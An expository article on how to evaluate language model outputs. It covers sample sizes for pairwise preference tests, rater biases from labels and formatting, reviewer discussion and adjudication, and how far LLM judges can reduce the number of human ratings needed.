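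Stopping with a small sample also exaggerates the difference. With 100 judgements, a model has to win about 60 to meet the standard. If its true share is 55%, every result that meets the standard in its favour will overstate its lead.

A study that finds no winner may still be evidence against a large difference between the models, though it doesn't show that they are equal. Surge AI's result has a 95% interval of about 49% to 56% for GPT-4o's share of decisive judgements. This leaves open which model people prefer for personal conversations, but makes a 60% preference for either one unlikely. A shop with a similar result could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

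## Can people tell models apart as well as they think?

It takes 731 judgements to confirm that a model wins 56% of comparisons, which may seem absurd to someone who found a clear favourite after trying two models for an afternoon. Choosing the better model takes three skills, and a person can be good at one but poor at the others. They have to notice that two answers differ, pick the better one, and work out from many such picks which model is better overall.

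### Noticing a difference

In a triangle test, a person gets three samples, two of them the same, and tries to pick the odd one out. A guess is right a third of the time. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) used this test on programs that clean up noisy recordings of speech. Listeners picked the odd one out in about 70% of 2,541 trials. Assuming they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about 55% of trials. Their accuracy ranged from barely above chance on some recordings to 100% on others.

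Two language models rarely give the same answer word for word, so a reader can easily see that the answers differ. The models also leave consistent signs of their origin. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models one story, news article or opinion piece at a time and asked which model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But people may not notice the signs that a program can find, and those signs may have nothing to do with quality.

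Differences in quality are often hard to see. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people each compared 12 pairs of answers from two versions of an assistant. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher automated correctness score 41 times, or 72%. If they had guessed at random on the 39 ties, they would have picked the higher-scoring answer in about 63% of all pairs. The scores came from an LLM judge, so some of the 16 disagreements may have been the judge's mistakes.

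### Thirty pairs

Suppose a reader compares two models on 30 prompts and always picks a winner, and that the better model would win 56% of such comparisons in the long run. The better model will win most of the 30 comparisons about 68% of the time, the worse model will win most of them about 20% of the time, and the two will tie about 12% of the time.

The result will often look decisive. Nearly half the time, one model will win at least 18 of the 30, and in one of eight such cases, the winner will be the worse model. A model has to win 21 to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the better model will do that only about 9% of the time.

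A reader may find all 30 choices easy and get them all right, with no sign that the majority favours the worse model. This can happen because luck affects which prompts are in the set as well as how the reader judges them. The reader would have to compare about 113 pairs for the majority to favour the better model nine times in ten. At the 79 seconds per pair that Broukhim and colleagues measured, this would take two and a half hours.

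Margins this small occur between real models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to the older GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three comparisons.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a public poll showing answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts, without saying which was which. As Mowshowitz recounts in *On GPT-4.5*, voters preferred the older model's answer on four of the five. Mowshowitz preferred it on three, mostly because both answers were bad and the older model's was slightly less bad. The poll was supposed to find out which model's answers were better, so the people who accused the voters of bad taste were assuming the result. Five prompts are also too few to show which model is better. A model that wins on 57% of prompts will lose on at least four out of five about 11% of the time, however many people vote.

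### Five stars and three stars

Outside blind comparisons, people usually know which model they are using, and what they have heard about it can affect how they rate it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in Britain to plan a week's holiday for two on £2,000 with a chatbot's help. Participants first chose between a model rated five stars for performance and one rated three, but both were GPT-4o mini.

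When participants saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. A randomly selected group also saw energy labels, which gave the three-star model a B and the five-star model an F. In that group, 39.3% chose the three-star model.

Within the energy-label group, the researchers then compared the ratings of the 105 people who had chosen five stars with those of the 68 who had chosen three.

| Median rating out of 7 | Chose five stars | Chose three stars |
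|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Both differences were statistically significant but moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group, the five-star user would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The groups did not differ detectably in how much they used the chatbot.

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. The model was the same, so its abilities can't explain the gap, but the people in the two groups may have been different. Someone who accepts two fewer stars to save energy may be harder to please, or less keen on AI, and might have given lower ratings regardless of the stars. Comparing everyone who saw the energy labels with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, because people were randomly assigned to see them or not. But the labels led only about 35% of people to choose the three-star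 model, so the measured effect would be about a third as large and much harder to detect.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people in the United States to one of six GPT or Claude models. They separately assigned each person, also at random, a description of a model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the reverse. Everyone then used their model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

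Before starting, people who had read an inflated description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. Morabito and colleagues report that this gap narrowed with use but did not fully close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

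Participants who produced better work did not become detectably more favourable to their model. Their opinions changed mainly according to whether the model had met their expectations. These results are only weak evidence that quality didn't matter, though. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another about as little. Scores this noisy would hide much of any real relationship between the quality of the work and participants' opinions.

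The paper concludes that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as the models. This goes too far, because each participant rated a single named model, while voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena compare two unnamed ones. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to hide model names from raters, as Morabito and colleagues recommend.

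### A public blind test

So many users complained about GPT-5 that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back a day after replacing it. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a website where visitors chose between unlabelled answers from the two models. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, they learned which model they had picked more often. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5.

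The posted results don't show whether people who missed GPT-4o could recognise it, because there is no record of which model each visitor claimed to prefer beforehand. Visitors also chose whether to post, and a surprising result makes a better post. They could take the test several times and share only the result they liked.

The shorter tests are also unreliable for individuals. Suppose someone would choose GPT-4o's answer 60% of the time in the long run. The website would still report a preference for GPT-5 about 32% of the time after five rounds and about 13% of the time after 20.

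The test also didn't cover everything that people had complained about. The developer instructed both models to give short, unformatted answers, because otherwise they would be too easy to tell apart. Many of the complaints came from people who used GPT-4o for companionship or creative work. They could prefer GPT-4o in a long conversation and GPT-5 on the website without being mistaken about either. Even Surge AI's much larger blind comparison, which used personal prompts, did not find a clear winner.

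### Practised readers

Some people may be much better judges than others. Wildeford argues in *GPT-5* that typical voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) can't tell a good model from a great one, just as they can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. Wildeford puts more trust in people with a good record of evaluating models in their own field, but gives no measurements of either group. The best evidence on practised readers comes from a different task, telling AI writing from human writing.

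Most people were already bad at telling machine-written text from human writing in 2021. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 people each read five texts (short stories, news articles or recipes) and say whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at most. When readers explained their answers, they mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content.

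*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that experience with language models made a large difference. Nine paid readers judged whether articles of under 1,000 words were AI-generated, as half of them were, and wrote a paragraph explaining each decision. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing, and five did so often. On the same 60 articles, where GPT-4o had written the AI-generated ones, the inexperienced readers were right about 52% of the time and the experienced readers about 94%. The experienced readers went on to judge 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

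Nine readers are a small group, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers first found one experienced reader who was nearly perfect, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well. None of them had any training for the task or learned which answers were wrong.

One of these experts caught between 87% and 100% of articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the expert caught none of its articles. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. The other four experts still caught at least 87% of o1-Pro's articles, whether or not the model had been told to avoid signs of AI writing.

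Detecting AI text is a different task from ranking models. Every article has a known author, so readers' guesses about who wrote it can be checked, but there may be no correct answer to which of two stories is better. An expert who knows that a model overuses the word "testament" can identify its writing without knowing whether its advice is sound.

Still, these results show that at least some people can see consistent differences between texts. A practised reader could plausibly also learn which faults to look for in a particular model's work. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code correctly noticed when it got worse.

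### Confidence and accuracy

Readers can feel confident whether or not they are accurate. In Russell and colleagues' first test, the inexperienced readers were guessing and the experienced ones were nearly always right, yet their average confidence ratings were similar, at 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5. A team choosing between two such reviewers would learn little about their accuracy from their confidence.

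Confidence didn't fall with accuracy in Clark and colleagues' study either. Readers did somewhat better than chance at telling GPT-2's text from human writing, but not GPT-3's. For both models, about half of their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

A label may also influence readers' judgements without changing their confidence much. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels attributing a comment to a person or an AI biased people's judgements of its logic. But for comments without a logical fallacy, average confidence stayed between 3.78 and 3.95 under every label.

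Confidence can still help separate clear cases from doubtful ones. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an LLM judge chose which of two stories was more like a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the judge's confidence was 5, people who rated their own at 4 or 5 agreed with it at least 94% of the time, while the least confident people agreed about 67% of the time. But when the judge's confidence was 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance, even among confident people.

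This measures agreement between people and the judge, which is a program, and both could be wrong. People probably agreed with the judge so often when they were confident because those pairs were easy. On harder pairs, a person's certainty did little to predict the judge's choice.

### Bold text and long answers

People can still see how a model presents its answers when its name is hidden. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from unnamed models. They estimated how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning, controlling for which models wrote the two answers and for the other features they measured.

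The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column converts these odds into the share of votes the answer would get if the two were otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

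These differences are small, but so are the leads between closely matched models. The share associated with bold text is almost the same as GPT-4o's 52.7% in Surge AI's comparison. Answer position made no detectable difference, and the model in the first position won 49.9% of votes.

Voters may like bold text, or better answers may often contain more of it. A model that organises an explanation well will probably emphasise the important parts, and a longer answer may be more complete. Length was much more strongly related to winning among short answers than among long ones, which makes sense if people want enough detail but don't value more beyond that. Bold text was also associated with winning for summaries and advice but not for translations, where it has little use. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people the same text with and without the bold.

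Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange with the models, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after more than one. The association between varied vocabulary and winning hardly changed. People who continue the conversation may pay less attention to formatting, but because they chose to continue, they may also differ from other voters in their needs or prompts.

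Adjusting for presentation can change a leaderboard considerably. When the adjustment included all the measured features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

If this kind of adjustment removed a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance, but neither adjustment improved the correlation. The researchers sensibly recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings.

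A correlation of 0.72 also suggests that Wildeford's view of ordinary voters is too harsh, since their combined votes tend to favour more capable models. But the 38 models differ widely in ability, so the correlation doesn't show that voters can tell two of the best apart.

### Testing a reader's own judgement

A team can measure how well its reviewers tell models apart without knowing which answers are better. In a triangle test, a reviewer sees three answers to the same prompt, two from one model and one from another, and tries to pick the odd one out. A reviewer who is guessing will be right on about 10 of 30 sets and has less than a 5% chance of being right on 15 or more. A reviewer who does no better than guessing can't reliably recognise the models' styles, which helps keep reviews blind.

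The team can also include some pairs in which both answers come from the same model, without telling the reviewers. Suppose a reviewer reports a strong preference in 70% of the two-model pairs and in 70% of the same-model pairs. The reviewer may be right each time, since one model can write a good answer and a bad one to the same prompt. But strong preferences are just as common when both answers come from the same model, so their frequency doesn't measure how much the two models differ.

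Reviewers should record each choice and their confidence in it before they learn which model wrote each output. The team can then compare the number of times each model was chosen with the reviewers' overall impressions. A reviewer who remembers one model as much better may find that they chose it in only 16 of 30 pairs.

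## Does it help when reviewers discuss what they read?

A tally can correct a reviewer who misremembers their own choices, but not one who has misread the refund rule. Someone else has to notice that mistake, and discussion gives them a chance to point it out. But discussion takes up several people's time at once, and reviewers can also talk one another into the same mistake.

### How reviewers work together

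In adjudication, reviewers usually label outputs alone and then settle only the ones they disagree about. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, built a version for sleep specialists. These specialists assign each 30 seconds of a night's recording to one of five sleep stages. Three of them classified a whole recording independently, and the software then sent the disputed segments to one specialist at a time, along with the others' labels and any reasons they had given. That specialist relabeled each segment and had to cite at least one rule from the official guidelines. A dispute ended when all three agreed or after each had taken one turn.

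A senior person can settle disputes instead. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an AI agent that answers questions about cancer patients' records. Two annotators worked out the answers separately, and a senior blood specialist ruled on their disagreements.

In group reading, several people discuss the same output as they read it. Schaekermann and colleagues first tried something similar, gathering three sleep technologists around a shared screen to discuss segments they had already labelled. Jokes about one another's labelling distracted them, and the most dominant members sometimes swayed the rest. A video call had similar problems, so the final version used written comments and hid everyone's names.

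A team can also give one expert the final say on everything. The expert asks colleagues for advice on hard cases, but their opinions don't count as votes.

### When argument corrects mistakes

Arguing can make people more accurate on hard questions that have a right answer. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked paid online workers whether a sentence implied that someone had lived in a particular place. The rules were tricky. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. Workers first answered alone, and the software then put pairs who disagreed into a text chat. A separate group read a counter-argument that another worker had written, and could then change their answers.

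Chatting raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading a counter-argument raised it by 6.8. In a word puzzle with many possible answers, chatting raised 12 workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

The chats about where people had lived took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, while reading and answering a counter-argument took 14 seconds. Chatting produced about two and a half times the improvement but took about 17 times as long per exchange, partly because workers had to wait for each other. Chen and colleagues recommend saving chats for the most difficult tasks. Their questions also had correct answers, so a worker could win by citing the right rule, but two reviewers who disagree about whether a reply is too curt may have no such rule.

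The sleep specialists had no answer key. All three agreed on 56% of the 10,349 segments at first and on 84% after adjudication, which left 37% of the disputes unresolved. They said they trusted the final labels more than their own first labels. But only one panel worked on each recording, so the study can't show whether another panel would have settled on the same labels.

### Agreement within a group and between groups

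People who discuss a case may come to agree with one another without agreeing much better with people outside the discussion. Thirteen physicians reviewed 95 hospital records and rated how far medical care had caused each patient's problem, first separately and then again after discussing the records in pairs. Agreement within pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement between physicians from different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40.

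*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in earlier research on scientific peer review. After two groups discuss the same submission separately, they agree with each other no more than before, and often less. Measuring agreement after reviewers have talked shows that they reached a consensus, but not whether another group would reach the same one.

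Discussion does sometimes improve agreement between groups. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two panels of three radiologists each examine 1,100 chest X-rays. The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in anonymous written comments. The table shows how well the two panels agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and also equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

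| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority votes | Present if anyone reported it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

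Most of the improvement came from taking a majority vote, which required no discussion. Discussion clearly added to the improvement for fractures and for fluid in the lungs, where radiologists differed over how strong the signs had to be. It made little difference to the other findings. The panels reached opposite conclusions about one possible collapsed lung.

Radiologists who had overlooked a fracture usually accepted it as soon as a colleague pointed it out. But the panels agreed just as well when the researchers simply counted a fracture as present if any of the three radiologists had reported it. Duggan and colleagues recommend this rule for findings that are easy to miss.

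Some errors, such as a refund promise that is wrong by one day, are hard to spot but obvious once someone mentions them. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch half of these errors. A majority vote will also catch only half, but a list of everything any of them flagged will contain seven-eighths. The team can then check the flagged outputs for false alarms without discussing the rest.

### Conformity

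Reviewers may change their answers because a colleague has a good argument, but also because the colleague is senior, confident or spoke first. Suppose three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, speak in turn, and the second and third each copy the first half the time. Their majority will be right only 82% of the time, instead of about 90% if they judged independently. But the second and third will each agree with the first on 84% of outputs, up from 68%. This higher agreement makes the group look more reliable, even though it has lost most of the accuracy gained by having three reviewers.

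Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first speaker has this kind of influence at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. For each of 1,544 borderline papers, they randomly chose whether to ask the most or the least favourable reviewer to open the discussion. They found no evidence that this choice affected which papers the conference accepted. Earlier experiments had found that the first speaker did influence the group. In one, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than its members' combined private opinions did.

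The conference's procedure may explain the difference. Reviewers had written full reviews before the discussion began, and they didn't know one another's names. The trial didn't include groups that talked before writing their reviews, so it can't show that these precautions prevented conformity. It also tested only the influence of the first speaker. Still, the precautions take little effort. Each reviewer can record a label and a one-line reason before seeing anyone else's, and the team can keep these original labels alongside the final ones.

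Teams also need the original labels to measure how consistently people apply a rubric. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged a language model's answers on a five-level scale. The paper reports their agreement before adjudication, a kappa of 0.45, because agreement after discussion would reflect the consensus rather than the rubric. *DeliChess* (2026) gives a similar warning about 12 trainee annotators, whose agreement with a set of reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they saw those labels. Conferring may also explain why the students sorting tweets in Setswana agreed almost perfectly on the ones they labelled at the same time.

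### Errors that nobody raises

If reviewers discuss only their disagreements, they will never discuss an error that all of them missed. The study of cancer records, for instance, accepted any answer that both annotators gave. Accepting shared answers works well only if shared mistakes are rare.

Cecil and Freedman (2026) found in *Beyond Majority Vote* that reviewers missed many errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. Medical experts and fact-checkers then adjudicated 834 selected sections. Reviewers had disagreed about only 402 of these, and another 389 were included because a language model had flagged a possible error that the reviewers had not. A typical first reviewer had caught only about a fifth of the errors identified through adjudication.

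The adjudicators often disagreed too. Two medical experts judged each of 114 sections and disagreed on 22. Medical experts agreed with fact-checkers about 73% of the time. One adjudicator's ruling is therefore an informed opinion that another might not share.

Earlier reviewers' comments may also have swayed the adjudicators. Medical experts judged each section before and after reading the comments, and some reported an error only afterwards. A comment can draw attention to a real error, but Cecil and Freedman warn that it can also be persuasive and wrong. A team could test for this by including a few plausible but false comments and counting how often adjudicators accept them.

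The adjudicators in this study read comments but did not talk to one another. Few experiments appear to have tested whether people judge language model outputs better after discussing them. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested discussion among language models instead. Groups of three models rated papers, and their consensus after discussion was modestly closer to human reviewers' verdicts than the average of their first ratings. This is weak evidence about people, who may defer to a manager or avoid an argument for reasons that don't apply to models.

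### One expert or several

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator". This could be a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, or the customer service director for a support assistant. The expert can take advice but decides what counts as good, so conflicting labels don't hold up the work. If a product seems to need five experts to judge a single interaction, it may be trying to do too much.

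Relying on a single expert makes sense when the company is free to choose the answer, as when it decides whether to refund the postage on a late parcel out of goodwill. It is riskier when the question is factual, because there are no other labels to reveal what the expert doesn't know. Having a second person independently label a small sample is a quick way to check.

Husain and Shankar accept that larger organisations working in different fields or cultures may need several annotators. Specialists in different fields may not need to discuss every output. If a chatbot answers questions about both treatment and insurance, a doctor can judge the medical claims and an insurance specialist can judge the rest.

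When people differ in their values, the purpose of discussion may be to understand the differences. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) discussed language model outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to learn about their priorities and concerns. They conclude that such discussions are valuable for drawing out views about how AI systems should behave. A developer needs to know when one group objects to an answer that another likes, and a majority vote would hide this. The study had a different goal from labelling errors more accurately, so it is not evidence that discussion improves accuracy.

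### Talking to reviewers about the task

A conversation can also reveal that reviewers don't understand what they are supposed to judge. Popp and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, had 20 people score texts from four language models, with five people using each of the team's four scoring methods, and then interviewed them all.

| Method | Minutes per person | People needed to compare four models | Total hours |
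|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | 26 | 32 | 14 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 285 | 182 |
| Yes-or-no agreement with a criterion | 33 | 382 | 208 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | 306 |

All four methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral last, but pairwise comparison reversed the order of the two models in between. The researchers recommend direct ratings as the cheapest method, but they used only five participants per method to estimate how many people each would need, so the totals are very rough. The times aren't fully comparable either, because people using best-worst scaling judged only two of the ten criteria, while those making pairwise comparisons had to judge all 28 pairs. A shop choosing between two models would need only one pair per prompt.

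The interviews showed that forty-five per cent of participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", partly because they felt they needed to know the writer's intentions. Some couldn't tell "readability" from "fluency", even though they had definitions of both. These problems couldn't be seen in the scores, so a team that looked only at the ratings might have mistaken this confusion for disagreement about the texts.

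*Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, reports that participants wrote much less than they said. They used only 18.3% of the comment boxes, often after a reminder. When the researchers redesigned the direct-rating form to ask specifically for the reasons behind each decision, five new participants wrote an average of 177 words, compared with 52 before the redesign, and took 16 minutes longer.

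The Fraunhofer work doesn't test group discussion, because participants talked to a supervisor and not to one another. It does suggest that a team should discuss the criteria with a few reviewers before collecting hundreds of labels.

A good discussion can also help people who weren't there. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) gave ten non-specialist eye-care professionals feedback on their mistakes. Those who also saw experts' discussions of the same cases better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis. A team that saves its discussions of hard outputs can use them to train new reviewers.

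### What an hour of discussion costs

Four people who talk for an hour use four reviewer hours. If they spend five minutes on each output, including reading it, they will cover 12 outputs. If they spent the same hour reading separately, at one minute per output, they would cover 240.

If a failure occurs in 1% of outputs, the group has an 11% chance of having an example among its 12, while the separate readers have a 91% chance of having one among their 240. Even if each separate reader notices only one failure in five, like the first reviewers of the medical answers, and the group notices every failure it meets, the separate readers have a 38% chance of finding the failure, more than three times the group's. Discussion would find more only if people reading alone noticed fewer than about one failure in twenty. If they miss that many because only one of the four knows enough to recognise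 the failure, that person should do the reading.

The same is true when a team compares two models. Suppose one model gives the more accurate answer on 60% of prompts, and a group of four reviewers discusses 12 pairs of answers and judges every pair correctly. The better model will win most of the pairs only about 67% of the time. If the four instead judge 240 pairs separately, and guess on half and judge the rest correctly, the better model will win most of the pairs about 93% of the time.

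Discussion may also leave the decision unchanged. Studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* estimate that it changes the funding outcome for only 10–13% of research proposals.

A team can get many of the benefits in much less time by discussing only a few outputs. Suppose each of four reviewers spends 45 minutes alone, judging ten outputs that everyone sees and 35 that nobody else does. Together they cover 150 different outputs. They then spend 15 minutes discussing three of their disagreements about the shared ten. It makes sense to choose disagreements that could lead to a written rule, such as whether "more than five days" includes the fifth day, because the rule will apply to many other outputs. If the rule changes the standard, reviewers also have to relabel the affected outputs among the other 140.

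## How much human reading can automated scoring replace?

Four reviewers who divide up their reading can judge about 150 outputs in an hour. An LLM judge can score thousands in that time at little cost. But if the judge gets the refund rule wrong, it will repeat the mistake on every output, and scoring more of them won't help. How much reading a team can hand over depends on how well the judge's scores predict careful reviewers' judgments, and the team can measure that only by having people read some of the same outputs.

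### Many biased scores or a few noisy ones

Suppose 10% of the shop assistant's answers are bad. An LLM judge catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so it flags 12.5% of answers, and its estimate of the failure rate is 2.5 percentage points too high. This error is the judge's bias, and scoring more answers does not reduce it.

Careful reviewers might have no bias, but a small sample is noisy. Their estimate will typically be off by about 4.2 points if they read 50 answers, and by about 1.5 if they read 400. They need to read 144 to bring their typical error down to 2.5 points, the size of the judge's bias. A team that can read only 50 answers would do better to trust this judge, but the team has no way of knowing that the judge's bias is that small.

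Wei and Jia studied this trade-off in 2021 using 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BERTScore, one of the metrics they tested, compares a system's translation with a reference translation. Even with unlimited outputs to score, it would score the worse system higher in about 9% of pairs. Matching that accuracy would take about 600 human judgements per system. On summaries, however, BERTScore scored the worse system higher about 34% of the time, so a metric that can replace hundreds of human judgements on one task may be unreliable on another.

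Wei and Jia argue that metrics also have an advantage when two systems are close in quality, because there are rarely enough human judgements to tell them apart. BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs where human judgements did not. But this shows only that the metric would consistently score the same system higher, which could be due to its bias. The comparison also treats the average of many human judgements as the truth, although crowdworkers and professional linguists sometimes rank translation systems differently.

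### Using people to correct the judge

Teams commonly have people label some outputs, check that an LLM judge agrees with them often enough, and then rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design that also uses the human labels in the final estimate. The judge scores every output, and people score a random subset to correct for the judge's errors.

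Suppose an automated judge flags 12.5% of 2,000 answers. Reviewers read a random 200 of the 2,000 and fail 24, or 12%. The judge flagged 30 of the same 200, or 15%. Since the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains a larger share of bad answers too, and the reviewers' 12% is probably too high an estimate for the full set.

The shop shouldn't subtract the full 2.5-point difference, because some of the judge's extra flags are mistakes. For a judge with these error rates, the best correction is about 0.6 of the difference, which gives 12 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 10.5%. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the reviewers', the best correction would be zero. The judge's bias cancels out because the shop compares the judge's flags only with the same judge's flags on other answers.

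How much human reading the judge saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores predict. R² is the square of the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the judge predicts human scores perfectly and 0 if the judge's scores are no help.

Suppose people working without a judge would need to rate n* outputs. If a judge scores N outputs and people rate a share π of them, the estimate is equally precise when

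σ²/n* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − R²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the human scores, and the left side is the variance of an average of n* human ratings. On the right, the first σ² gives the variance that would remain if people rated all N outputs. The rest is the penalty for leaving some of them to the judge. It grows as people rate a smaller share, and shrinks as the judge gets better at predicting their ratings. The number of outputs people rate, n, is πN, so we can rearrange the formula to get

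n ≈ (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

In Kim's example, the target is the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, people need to rate 0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035), or about 65. At Aledhari and colleagues' pace of 5.8 minutes per output, that takes a little over six hours, compared with 19 hours for 200 outputs. Having the judge score more outputs reduces the number of human ratings needed, but never below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

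| R² | Human ratings if the judge scores 400 | If it scores 2,000 | Minimum, however many it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

A judge with an R² of 0 saves no human reading. When R² is high, most of the possible saving comes from the first few thousand judged outputs, so looking for a better judge is usually more worthwhile than running the same one on more outputs.

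### What the design assumes

The method works only if the team randomly selects which outputs people read and knows each output's chance of being selected. These chances can differ, as long as the team weights the results to account for the differences.

Kim has people rate more of the outputs where the judge is weakest. Suppose two groups each contain 500 outputs, and the judge's R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. If they rated the same share of each group, they would need to rate about 101. The largest reduction Kim reports from splitting the work this way is 12.9%, so a simple random subset is usually good enough.

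The team also needs an estimate of R² before it starts. If a pilot of 50 outputs gives an R² of 0.7, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.82. In Kim's example, the team would then need between 40 and 100 human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value of R².

The judge is harder to check when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are bad, a random sample of 65 will contain fewer than one bad answer on average, which is too few to show how the judge treats them. The shop would have to read a larger share of the flagged answers and give each one less weight to correct for their larger share. It would still need to read some answers that the judge passed.

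Kim also takes human ratings as the standard. If the reviewers have misread the guidelines, the method will correct the judge towards their mistake.

### Why high agreement may save little

The shop's judge agrees with careful reviewers on 93.5% of answers, but most of that agreement is on good answers, as it is between two reviewers when failures are rare. The judge's R² is only 0.46, so even with 2,000 judged answers, the shop needs 113 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings without the judge.

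Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no better than the model it is judging can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The proof covers pass-or-fail scores and a random human sample. In that setting, no method that corrects the judge's bias can make one human label worth more than 1/(1 − R²) labels. This is the same limit as Kim's minimum, since an R² of 0.7 makes each label worth at most 3.3. But if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly, R² can't exceed 0.5, so each label is worth at most two.

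Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes in grading all 1,000, missing 50 of the bad answers and wrongly flagging 50 good ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, and the R² between its verdicts and the human labels is only about 0.20. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fifth.

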